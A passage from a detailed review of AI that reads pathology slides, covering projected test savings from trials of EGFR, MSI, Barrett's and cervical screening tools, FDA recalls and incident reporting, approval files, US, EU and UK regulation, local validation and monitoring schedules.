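Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested whether EAGLE, the EGFR model mentioned earlier, could replace some of these rapid tests. The laboratory treats a tumour as negative if its slide scores below a lower threshold and as positive if it scores above an upper one. Only tumours with scores in between have the rapid test. Every patient still needs sequencing, partly because EAGLE can't tell which EGFR mutation is present and different mutations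 need different drugs.

The team used data from earlier patients to choose three pairs of thresholds, then ran EAGLE silently at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York from May to August 2024. Its AUROC was 0.890 on the 197 samples from primary lung tumours. The median time to a result was 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test.

The combination of EAGLE and the rapid test would have avoided 18% of rapid tests at the most cautious thresholds, with a negative predictive value of 97.1%, and 43% at the least cautious, with a negative predictive value of 96.3%. That works out to about four missed mutations in the first case and five in the second.

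The table scales the results to 1,000 patients, 335 of whom have a mutation, roughly the share that the trial's figures imply. The column for the rapid test alone uses the test's sensitivity (91.8%) and specificity (99.3%) in 1,685 patients at the same hospital.

| Per 1,000 patients | Rapid test for all | Cautious | Middle | Least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper thresholds | None | 0.004 and 0.999 | 0.023 and 0.997 | 0.038 and 0.995 |
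| Rapid tests done | 1,000 | 822 | 629 | 569 |
| Rapid tests avoided | 0 | 178 | 371 | 431 |
| Mutations missed | 27 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| False positives | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Moving from the cautious to the least cautious thresholds avoids another 253 rapid tests and misses five more mutations, or about 50 tests avoided for each extra miss. This rate is very uncertain because it comes from a difference of about one patient in the trial. At the least cautious setting, the confidence interval for the negative predictive value (93.0% to 99.2%) is consistent with about 5 to 48 missed mutations per 1,000 patients. This uncertainty also makes the table weak evidence that adding EAGLE catches more mutations than the rapid test alone.

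If the model replaced more tests, it could miss many more mutations. Rakaee and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 84% for replacing 57% of rapid tests. At that sensitivity, the model would miss about 54 of the 335 mutations, though their study involved different patients and a different hospital.

Sequencing would later find most of the missed mutations, but by then a patient might have started treatment with the wrong drug. Skipping the rapid test leaves more tissue for sequencing, which could prevent other misses and some repeat biopsies. Campanella and colleagues expect this benefit but could not measure it, because every patient in the silent trial still had the rapid test. The thresholds apply only to primary tumours. In the earlier patients used to set them, EAGLE's AUROC was 0.896 for primary tumours and 0.760 for metastases.

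### Mismatch-repair tests in bowel cancer

Guidelines recommend testing every new bowel cancer for faulty mismatch repair, the DNA repair defect that causes MSI. Missing a case can deprive the patient of an effective immunotherapy and leave a family unaware of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel and other cancers.

*Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool made by the company Owkin on slides from 600 consecutive patients, scanned on two machines. For each scanner, the researchers set the threshold so that the tool missed one of 30 known MSI tumours, then used that threshold on the remaining usable slides.

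| | Ventana DP200 scanner | Philips UFS scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Slides scored | 537 | 554 |
| Laboratory tests avoided | 210 (39%) | 222 (40%) |
| MSI tumours missed | 2 of 83 | 4 of 86 |

The tool rules out almost half of patients without MSI, as Saillard and colleagues write, but a laboratory would save only about two in five of its MSI tests, because it would still test the other patients without MSI and nearly all those with it. The saving would be slightly smaller once the laboratory also tested tumours that the tool rejected for having too little cancer on the slide.

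A pathologist reviewed the four missed tumours and found that they had well-formed glands and none of the features usually associated with MSI. Calibration also adds some work, because about 15% of bowel cancers have MSI and a laboratory would have to test around 200 patients by the usual methods to collect 30 positive slides.

PANProfiler Colorectal, a more ambitious tool from the British company Panakeia, returns "stable", "unstable" or "indeterminate", and only indeterminate cases would need a laboratory test. Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues (2025), in *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer*, tested it on 3,576 slides from 1,243 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It gave a definite answer for 86.6% of slides, and those answers matched the laboratory result for 92.5% of unstable tumours and 94.0% of stable ones.

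Because stable tumours are far more common, those similar percentages produced very different numbers of errors. About 30 unstable slides received a "stable" result, while about 160 stable slides received an "unstable" one. Only about 70% of "unstable" results therefore matched the laboratory result. Some of the mismatches may be laboratory errors, but a hospital that gave immunotherapy based on the AI result alone could treat many patients with a drug unlikely to help them. The share of slides that received a definite answer ranged from 71% in Northern Ireland to 94% in Wales, though Wales had only 54 slides.

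Bass and colleagues compare their test replacement rate of 86.6% with a rate of 46% to 47% in an earlier study, evidently the MSIntuit validation. But 46% to 47% is MSIntuit's specificity. It would replace 39% to 40% of tests, as the table shows, so the gap is wider than they state. MSIntuit also missed fewer MSI tumours, 2% to 5% compared with 7.5% of those PANProfiler classified, and every case it flags goes on to a confirmatory test. The review *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* also treats confirmation by a laboratory test as necessary.

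### Referral for endoscopy

In the test used in the British Barrett's trial, the patient swallows a capsule on a thread. The capsule releases a small sponge, which a nurse pulls out with cells from the gullet. A pathologist looks for goblet cells, the sign of Barrett's, on one slide stained with H&E and another stained for TFF3. A positive result usually leads to endoscopy.

Bouzid, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling large-scale screening of Barrett's esophagus using weakly supervised deep learning*, trained one model on each kind of slide. On 725 patients from a separate trial, the H&E model missed about 92 of the 329 people with Barrett's (sensitivity 72.0%) and wrongly flagged about 47 of the 396 without it (specificity 88.1%).

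Barrett's is less common among people with reflux symptoms, at 5% to 12%. If 80 of 1,000 people screened had it, screening with the H&E model alone would send 58 of them for endoscopy and miss 22. It would also send about 109 people without Barrett's, so nearly two thirds of the endoscopies would find no Barrett's.

Bouzid and colleagues describe two ways of combining the models with pathologists, and don't propose using the H&E model alone. One would cut pathologists' workload to 48% of its present level without reducing accuracy, and the other would cut TFF3 staining to 37%. They calculated both figures from stored slides.

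The reference standard also favours referral. A pathologist who reviewed the cases that both models missed found that many H&E slides showed few or no clear goblet cells. The original readers had called such doubtful cases positive to avoid missing disease. A model trained on these labels learns to call doubtful cases positive too, as Adamson and Welch would predict. This may be reasonable in screening, but it means more endoscopies.

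### Referral for colposcopy

Many countries now screen for cervical cancer by testing for HPV. Most women with a positive test have no serious disease, so a laboratory checks their cervical cells to help decide who needs colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix that often includes biopsies. The laboratory may use a Pap smear or a dual stain, which marks two proteins that rarely occur together in healthy cells.

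*Closing the Automation Gap* (Lahrmann, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested Cytoreader-V2, which reads dual-stained slides, on slides from 3,095 women in a Californian screening programme. On biopsy, 218 of the women had CIN3+, meaning severe precancer or worse. The setting shown here requires at least two positive image tiles, each with a likelihood above 50%. The counts are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

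| Method | CIN3+ missed | Referred without CIN3+ | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pap smear | 31 | 1,672 | 60% |
| Dual stain, read by people | 22 | 1,364 | 50% |
| Dual stain, read by Cytoreader-V2 | 28 | 1,214 | 45% |

Compared with people reading the same stain, the AI would send 150 fewer women without CIN3+ for colposcopy but miss six more cases of CIN3+. Whether avoiding 25 of these colposcopies justifies missing one more case depends partly on how soon the women would be screened again. The AI's results may be slightly too favorable because Lahrmann and colleagues compared several settings on these women and highlighted the best one.

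About two thirds of the reduction in referrals compared with the Pap smear comes from the stain rather than the AI. The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, reports that the earlier version of the AI-based dual stain system reduced referrals by about a third compared with Pap smears, from 60% to 42%. A laboratory that already uses the dual stain should expect a smaller change.

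AI can also reduce referrals without a special stain. Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*, cite a study of ordinary cervical slides from HPV-positive women in which AI lowered the referral rate by 9.4 percentage points and was about as sensitive as human readers. They also cite a model for women with borderline smears that was more sensitive (92.9% versus 89.3%) and more specific (49.7% versus 34.3%) than an HPV test.

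*The artificial intelligence-assisted cytology diagnostic system in large-scale cervical cancer screening*, the largest study, covers 0.7 million women. Cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the results that AI classified as normal. If the cytologists were right about those slides, AI could safely remove much of their routine work. AI-assisted reading also found more moderate or severe precancer than manual reading, with little loss of specificity. Moderate precancer often disappears without treatment, so some of the extra diagnoses may have been overdiagnoses that led to unnecessary procedures, while others may have prevented cancer.

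### Measured changes and projections

No published study seems to have measured rates of repeat biopsy or specialist referral before and after a hospital installed AI to read tissue slides. The studies in working hospitals measured earlier steps, such as extra stains and second opinions. The figures for rapid EGFR tests, mismatch-repair tests and endoscopy workloads are projections from cases in which the AI did not affect care. Lahrmann and colleagues' referral rates are also projections, because they are based on which patients would have been referred under each method.

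People who repeat a projection can present it as a result. The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology* states that using EAGLE in clinical practice reduced the need for rapid tests by up to 43%, although the trial was silent and no patient skipped a test. Campanella and colleagues say that a trial in which doctors act on EAGLE's predictions is still needed.

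The Articulate Pro team projects that AI could save NHS patients 100,000 days of waiting. The team got this figure by applying the one-day saving, which was significant at only one hospital, to as many as 100,000 prostate biopsies a year.

Hospitals could measure repeat biopsies with records they already keep. If 10% of men normally had another biopsy within a year, a trial would need about 3,200 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. It would also have to count cancers diagnosed later, because missing more disease can also reduce repeat biopsies.

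## Incident reports, approval files and laboratory rules

When an AI tool misreads a slide in a hospital, the error may not reach a public record. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions linked to their devices, and the FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. The FDA also publishes recalls, including software fixes. These records contain several reports of faults in slide scanners and viewing software, but very little about AI that reads tissue.

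### Recalls and adverse events

The FDA groups software that marks suspicious areas on tissue slides under the product code QPN. Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* lists only two products with that code, Paige Prostate and Ibex's Galen Second Read. There seem to be no published recalls of either product and no public British or European safety notices about similar tools. The FDA does not allow manufacturers of QPN products to combine malfunctions in summary reports, so each reportable malfunction should have its own entry in the FDA's MAUDE database, which hospitals can search before buying.

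The existing recalls mostly concern mix-ups. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall navify Digital Pathology software* (2026) covers a Roche viewing system that could show an image with the wrong specimen or slide label. The fault occurred within a single patient's case, when several specimens were named in a particular style. Roche had received two complaints from outside the United States, and told users to cross-check the labels until it released a corrected version in May 2026. AI does not protect against this kind of fault, because it could correctly find cancer in an image that the viewing software then labels as coming from the wrong part of the prostate.

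A Hamamatsu scanner recalled in 2023 could store the wrong barcode, so a pathologist might open another patient's slide, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Hamamatsu Corporation recalls NanoZoomer S360MD Slide scanner system*. In October 2025, CellaVision warned users that a blood-cell analyser might read the previous slide's barcode and assign results to the wrong sample, the FDA reports.

*Device Recall ScanScope System*, an entry in a database run by investigative journalists at ICIJ, lists the recall of an older system that included image-analysis programs for scoring breast cancer stains. The system classified cells by features such as colour, size and shape.

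The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarises a study of MAUDE reports on medical devices that use machine learning. Mammography accounted for 69% of the reports, and most events were near misses. The number of reports also depends on how many hospitals use a device and how readily they report problems, so the 69% figure doesn't show that AI for mammography is more dangerous than AI for pathology.

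### Why an AI error rarely becomes a report

Suppose an AI tool labels a slide "not suspicious", and the pathologist also misses the small cancer on it and signs a report that says "benign". If the cancer is found two years later, a reviewer will see a tumour that a pathologist overlooked. Unless the hospital recorded the AI output, nobody can tell whether it influenced the diagnosis, and the hospital will probably treat the case as human error.

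A tool can also miss a cancer without malfunctioning. In tests for the FDA, Paige Prostate missed the cancer on 17 of 311 cancerous slides, so users should expect some misses. A rise in the miss rate would suggest a problem, but it can't be detected from MAUDE, which doesn't record how many slides a tool has read.

An error can also be missing from the database because hospitals didn't discover it, didn't check the AI's part in it, or didn't report it. In a hypothetical case, hospitals might discover 50 of 100 harmful errors, check the AI's part in five of those, and report only one.

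Even a report that names an AI system may not show what caused the harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes injuries in operations that used TruDi, a surgical navigation system. Reuters notes that FDA reports can be incomplete and aren't meant to determine causes. The system's owner said the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

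A lack of reports can still be used to argue for lighter regulation. In comments to the US government, the Digital Pathology Association cited a government analysis that found a lack of non-fatal events in MAUDE over ten years for certain Class II devices, the FDA's middle risk class. The devices may have been safe, but under-reporting would produce the same result.

### A research finding filed as an incident

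Lists of AI incidents can also include events with no known harm to anyone. The OECD's monitor collects news articles and uses AI to label them. Its December 2025 entry on the Harvard audit that introduced FAIR-Path classifies the event as an "AI incident" with physical injury as the type of harm. According to the generated explanation, the models' use directly led to harm. But the researchers had measured accuracy on stored slides, and the entry identifies no patient who received a wrong diagnosis.

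The monitor also labelled coverage of the same study inconsistently. It labelled 12 of the 15 articles about the study as incidents, two as hazards (harm that could plausibly occur) and one as "complementary information". Two Spanish outlets ran the story under the same headline, but the monitor labelled one article a hazard and the other complementary information. The entry also includes two unrelated articles, one about a tool for analysing genes.

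The OECD says the monitor's information does not represent its official views. The entry is useful for finding the study, but counting such entries is not a reliable way to estimate how often pathology AI injures patients, because the count would include research findings and leave out errors that never made the news.

### The FDA's file on Paige Prostate

An approval file records how a tool performed before it went on sale and where its maker tested it. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021. Besides the trial with 16 pathologists described earlier, the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics covers a test of the software alone on 728 slides, each from a different patient. To succeed on a cancer slide, the software had to flag it and mark a spot close to the tumour. It failed on 17 slides, calling nine benign and marking the wrong place on the other eight.

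| Origin of the slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The US centre that supplied the training slides | 128 of 136 (94.1%) | 177 of 183 (96.7%) |
| 217 other sites | 166 of 175 (94.9%) | 215 of 234 (91.9%) |

The false-alarm rate was about two and a half times as high on slides from elsewhere (8.1% versus 3.3%). The summary attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, which also caused errors in the stress tests. The test was narrower than the number of sites suggests. The other sites had prepared the slides, but the US centre scanned them all on a single machine, so the test covered many laboratories' staining but not their scanners.

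A smaller test checked whether the software gave the same answer when a slide was scanned again. The software classified all 35 cancer slides correctly on each of three scanners. But it classified only 30 of 36 benign slides correctly on all three, so one in six had at least one false alert. All three scanners were at the same US centre.

The file gives the number of slides by race but not the software's accuracy for each group. The 311 cancer slides included 26 from Black patients and 11 from Asian patients. If the software had detected cancer in 25 of the 26, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in Black patients would run from about 81% to 99%. The FDA requires the labelling for this type of software to describe situations in which it may perform poorly, including in "certain subpopulations", but groups this small can reveal only very large differences in accuracy.

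The authorisation is narrow:

- It covers H&E slides of prostate needle biopsies, scanned on the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and displayed in Paige's own viewer.
- Pathologists must read the whole slide and decide on a diagnosis before they see the output.
- The software doesn't grade or measure cancer.
- The authorised version is locked, which means that it doesn't keep learning from new cases.

These limits matter when a hospital compares studies. The version in the British Articulate Pro study also suggested grades, and in one phase pathologists could look at its output whenever they wished. The FDA's decision doesn't cover either use. According to Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, Galen Second Read also takes its images from the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. A US hospital with another make of scanner therefore can't use either product as authorised.

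The FDA listed two risks to health, false negatives and false positives, and relied on testing and labelling to control them. It did not list automation bias separately, though requiring pathologists to read the slide first should reduce it. The reader trial excluded slides with blur, folds or other scanning problems, which hospitals will encounter in ordinary work.

### US rules for approved and laboratory-built tools

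FDA authorisation applies to a product that a company sells. A laboratory that builds its own model, or uses an authorised one outside its labelling, is generally considered to be running a laboratory-developed test. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to bring most of these tests under its device controls over four years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* explains that a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that such tests are not devices. The FDA restored the regulation's earlier wording that September, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests*.

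Federal standards still require laboratories to establish how well their tests perform. For a laboratory-built tool, this may be the only check before the laboratory uses it on patients' slides. A company that sells diagnostic software still needs FDA authorisation.

Albert (2025) reports in CAP Today that a laboratory needs to do its own full validation even of an AI tool that the FDA has cleared. Nicholas Spies, a member of the AI committee of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), told her that laboratories should be at least as rigorous with AI as with an ordinary laboratory test. An ordinary validation may not be enough, because it can miss biases, unusual cases and changes in the patient population.

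Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a concept paper for the College, that no formal guidelines yet existed for checking machine learning systems in pathology. They made 15 recommendations, including to keep monitoring a model after installation. The AI committee then began a broader guide, from developing a model to monitoring it, and planned to submit it to a journal in 2026.

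The College's accreditation checklist is more binding, since accredited laboratories must follow it. The December 2025 edition has a revised section on digital pathology, according to Newitt (2026). The chair of the College's accreditation council explained in a podcast that laboratories must now include digital pathology in their quality programme, for example by tracking scanning failures and comparing diagnoses made from glass and from screens (College of American Pathologists, 2026). These checks would catch a failing scanner, but they could miss a scan that misleads an AI model, because pathologists can still make the same diagnosis from it as from the glass slide.

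### Separate checks on scanner and algorithm

The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) advises laboratories to validate the scanner first and then the algorithm on images from that scanner. A laboratory that tests only the combination can't tell whether the scanner or the algorithm caused an error. Allerton (2026) writes in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanner.

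Silberman and colleagues accept a concordance study in place of a full validation for each new scanner. The laboratory scans the same slides on the original scanner and the new one, then checks whether the algorithm's results match. They give a kappa above 0.8, or agreement of at least 95%, as examples of a good result, and say that riskier tasks need stricter limits.

Those example limits would be too loose for cancer detection. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 of 1,000 slides on the old scanner. On the new one it flags only 70 of the same 100 and no others. It gives the same answer for 970 slides, or 97%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.844, so:

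κ = (0.97 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.81

The new scanner meets both limits even though the algorithm has lost 30% of its alerts. A laboratory should therefore calculate agreement separately for flagged and unflagged slides, and have a pathologist examine every slide on which the algorithm's result changed.

### European and British rules

In the European Union, software that diagnoses disease from tissue falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Software for diagnosing cancer belongs to class C, the second highest of four risk classes, so an independent organisation called a notified body must review the evidence. In 2024 the EU gave older, self-declared products in class C until the end of 2028 to meet this requirement, subject to conditions. A hospital may build a tool for its own use if it meets conditions on quality and safety. Most European laboratories are accredited under ISO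 15189, a standard that requires them to validate their tests.

Great Britain still uses a transitional system based on the older European rules, under which manufacturers of most such software can declare compliance themselves. A hospital there can therefore buy a tool that no outside body has reviewed. Most of the products that Matthews and colleagues examined had no outside review. Northern Ireland follows the newer EU regulation.

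The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and automatic logs. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside safety review, including most diagnostic software.

Logs could make it much easier to investigate errors, because they could record what the AI displayed and when the pathologist opened it. But the Act only requires hospitals to keep them for six months, and a missed prostate cancer may not be discovered for years. A hospital that wants to learn from such cases should store the AI output for as long as it stores the slide.

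### Local validation

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested Ibex's prostate tool on 318 of its own slides, 104 with cancer and 214 without, before using it on patients. The pathology chair reviewed every slide and included small cancers, unusual types and benign tissue that resembles cancer. According to Albert, the tool rated 91% of the cancer slides as high probability and the rest as medium, so it missed none. It also rated two benign slides as high probability.

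The laboratory reported a sensitivity of 100%, counting both medium and high ratings as positive, and a specificity of 99%, counting only high ratings as positive. Pathologists there look at both medium and high slides when they decide which cases need extra stains, so the number of benign slides rated medium also matters, but Albert does not give it. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 104 cancer slides is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.9%. A laboratory would need about 300 cancer slides without a miss to rule out a rate above 1%.

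### Monitoring after installation

A tool that passes its first test can still deteriorate. Matthew Hanna of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center told Albert that sudden failures are easy to notice because they affect almost every case. Small changes in stains, reagents or patients are harder to detect.

Pittsburgh runs a daily control on a tool that measures IHC stains. Each month, staff run this and other models, including one for prostate cancer, on a standard set of images and compare the results with the models' original output. They also aim to check performance in practice at least every six months. The schedule below combines Pittsburgh's intervals with checks based on the stress tests.

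| When | Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Rescan a control slide and record the share of slides flagged | Sudden scanner or software fault |
| Monthly | Rerun stored images and compare with the original output | Unannounced software change |
| Every six months | Compare the output with final diagnoses in recent cases | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| New scanner or settings | Scan the same glass slides before and after | Shifted scores |
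| New stain or reagent | Stain fresh slices from stored tissue | Sensitivity to colour |
| New software version | Repeat the local validation | New errors or a wrong threshold |

A laboratory can easily track the share of slides a tool flags because this needs no reference standard. If a tool normally flags 30% of slides and the laboratory scans 200 a day, the daily figure will usually vary by chance between about 20% and 40% (three standard errors either side), so a fall to 25% would go unnoticed. Over a month of 4,000 slides, the range narrows to about 28% to 32%, and the same fall would stand out. The real ranges are somewhat wider because slides from one patient resemble each other. A change in the patients could also cause the fall, so the laboratory should investigate before it blames the software.

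The laboratory also needs to log disagreements between the pathologist and the AI. For each one, it can record the pathologist's first opinion, the AI output, the final diagnosis and any later test, along with the scanner, stain batch and software version. Staff can then use the log to check whether most of the false alerts come from one scanner. As with any second read, the laboratory also has to recheck a random sample of slides that neither the pathologist nor the AI found suspicious.

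The laboratory should decide in advance when to suspend the tool, because staff may be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. For example, it could test the tool on 100 newly confirmed cancer slides from different patients every six months and suspend it after eight or more misses. If the true sensitivity is still 97%, the laboratory has about a 1% chance of suspending a sound tool at each test. If the sensitivity has fallen to 90%, it has about a 79% chance of detecting the drop. A laboratory that wants to detect smaller drops needs more slides.

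A laboratory can easily suspend an AI used as a second reader, because pathologists can go on reading every slide. Suspension is harder when the AI has replaced a laboratory test, as with a pre-screen for microsatellite instability, because the laboratory has to keep enough staff and reagents to resume testing every patient at short notice.

No laboratory seems to have published long-term results from monitoring an AI tool that reads tissue slides. Albert describes Pittsburgh's schedule, but not how often checks have failed or how the staff responded.
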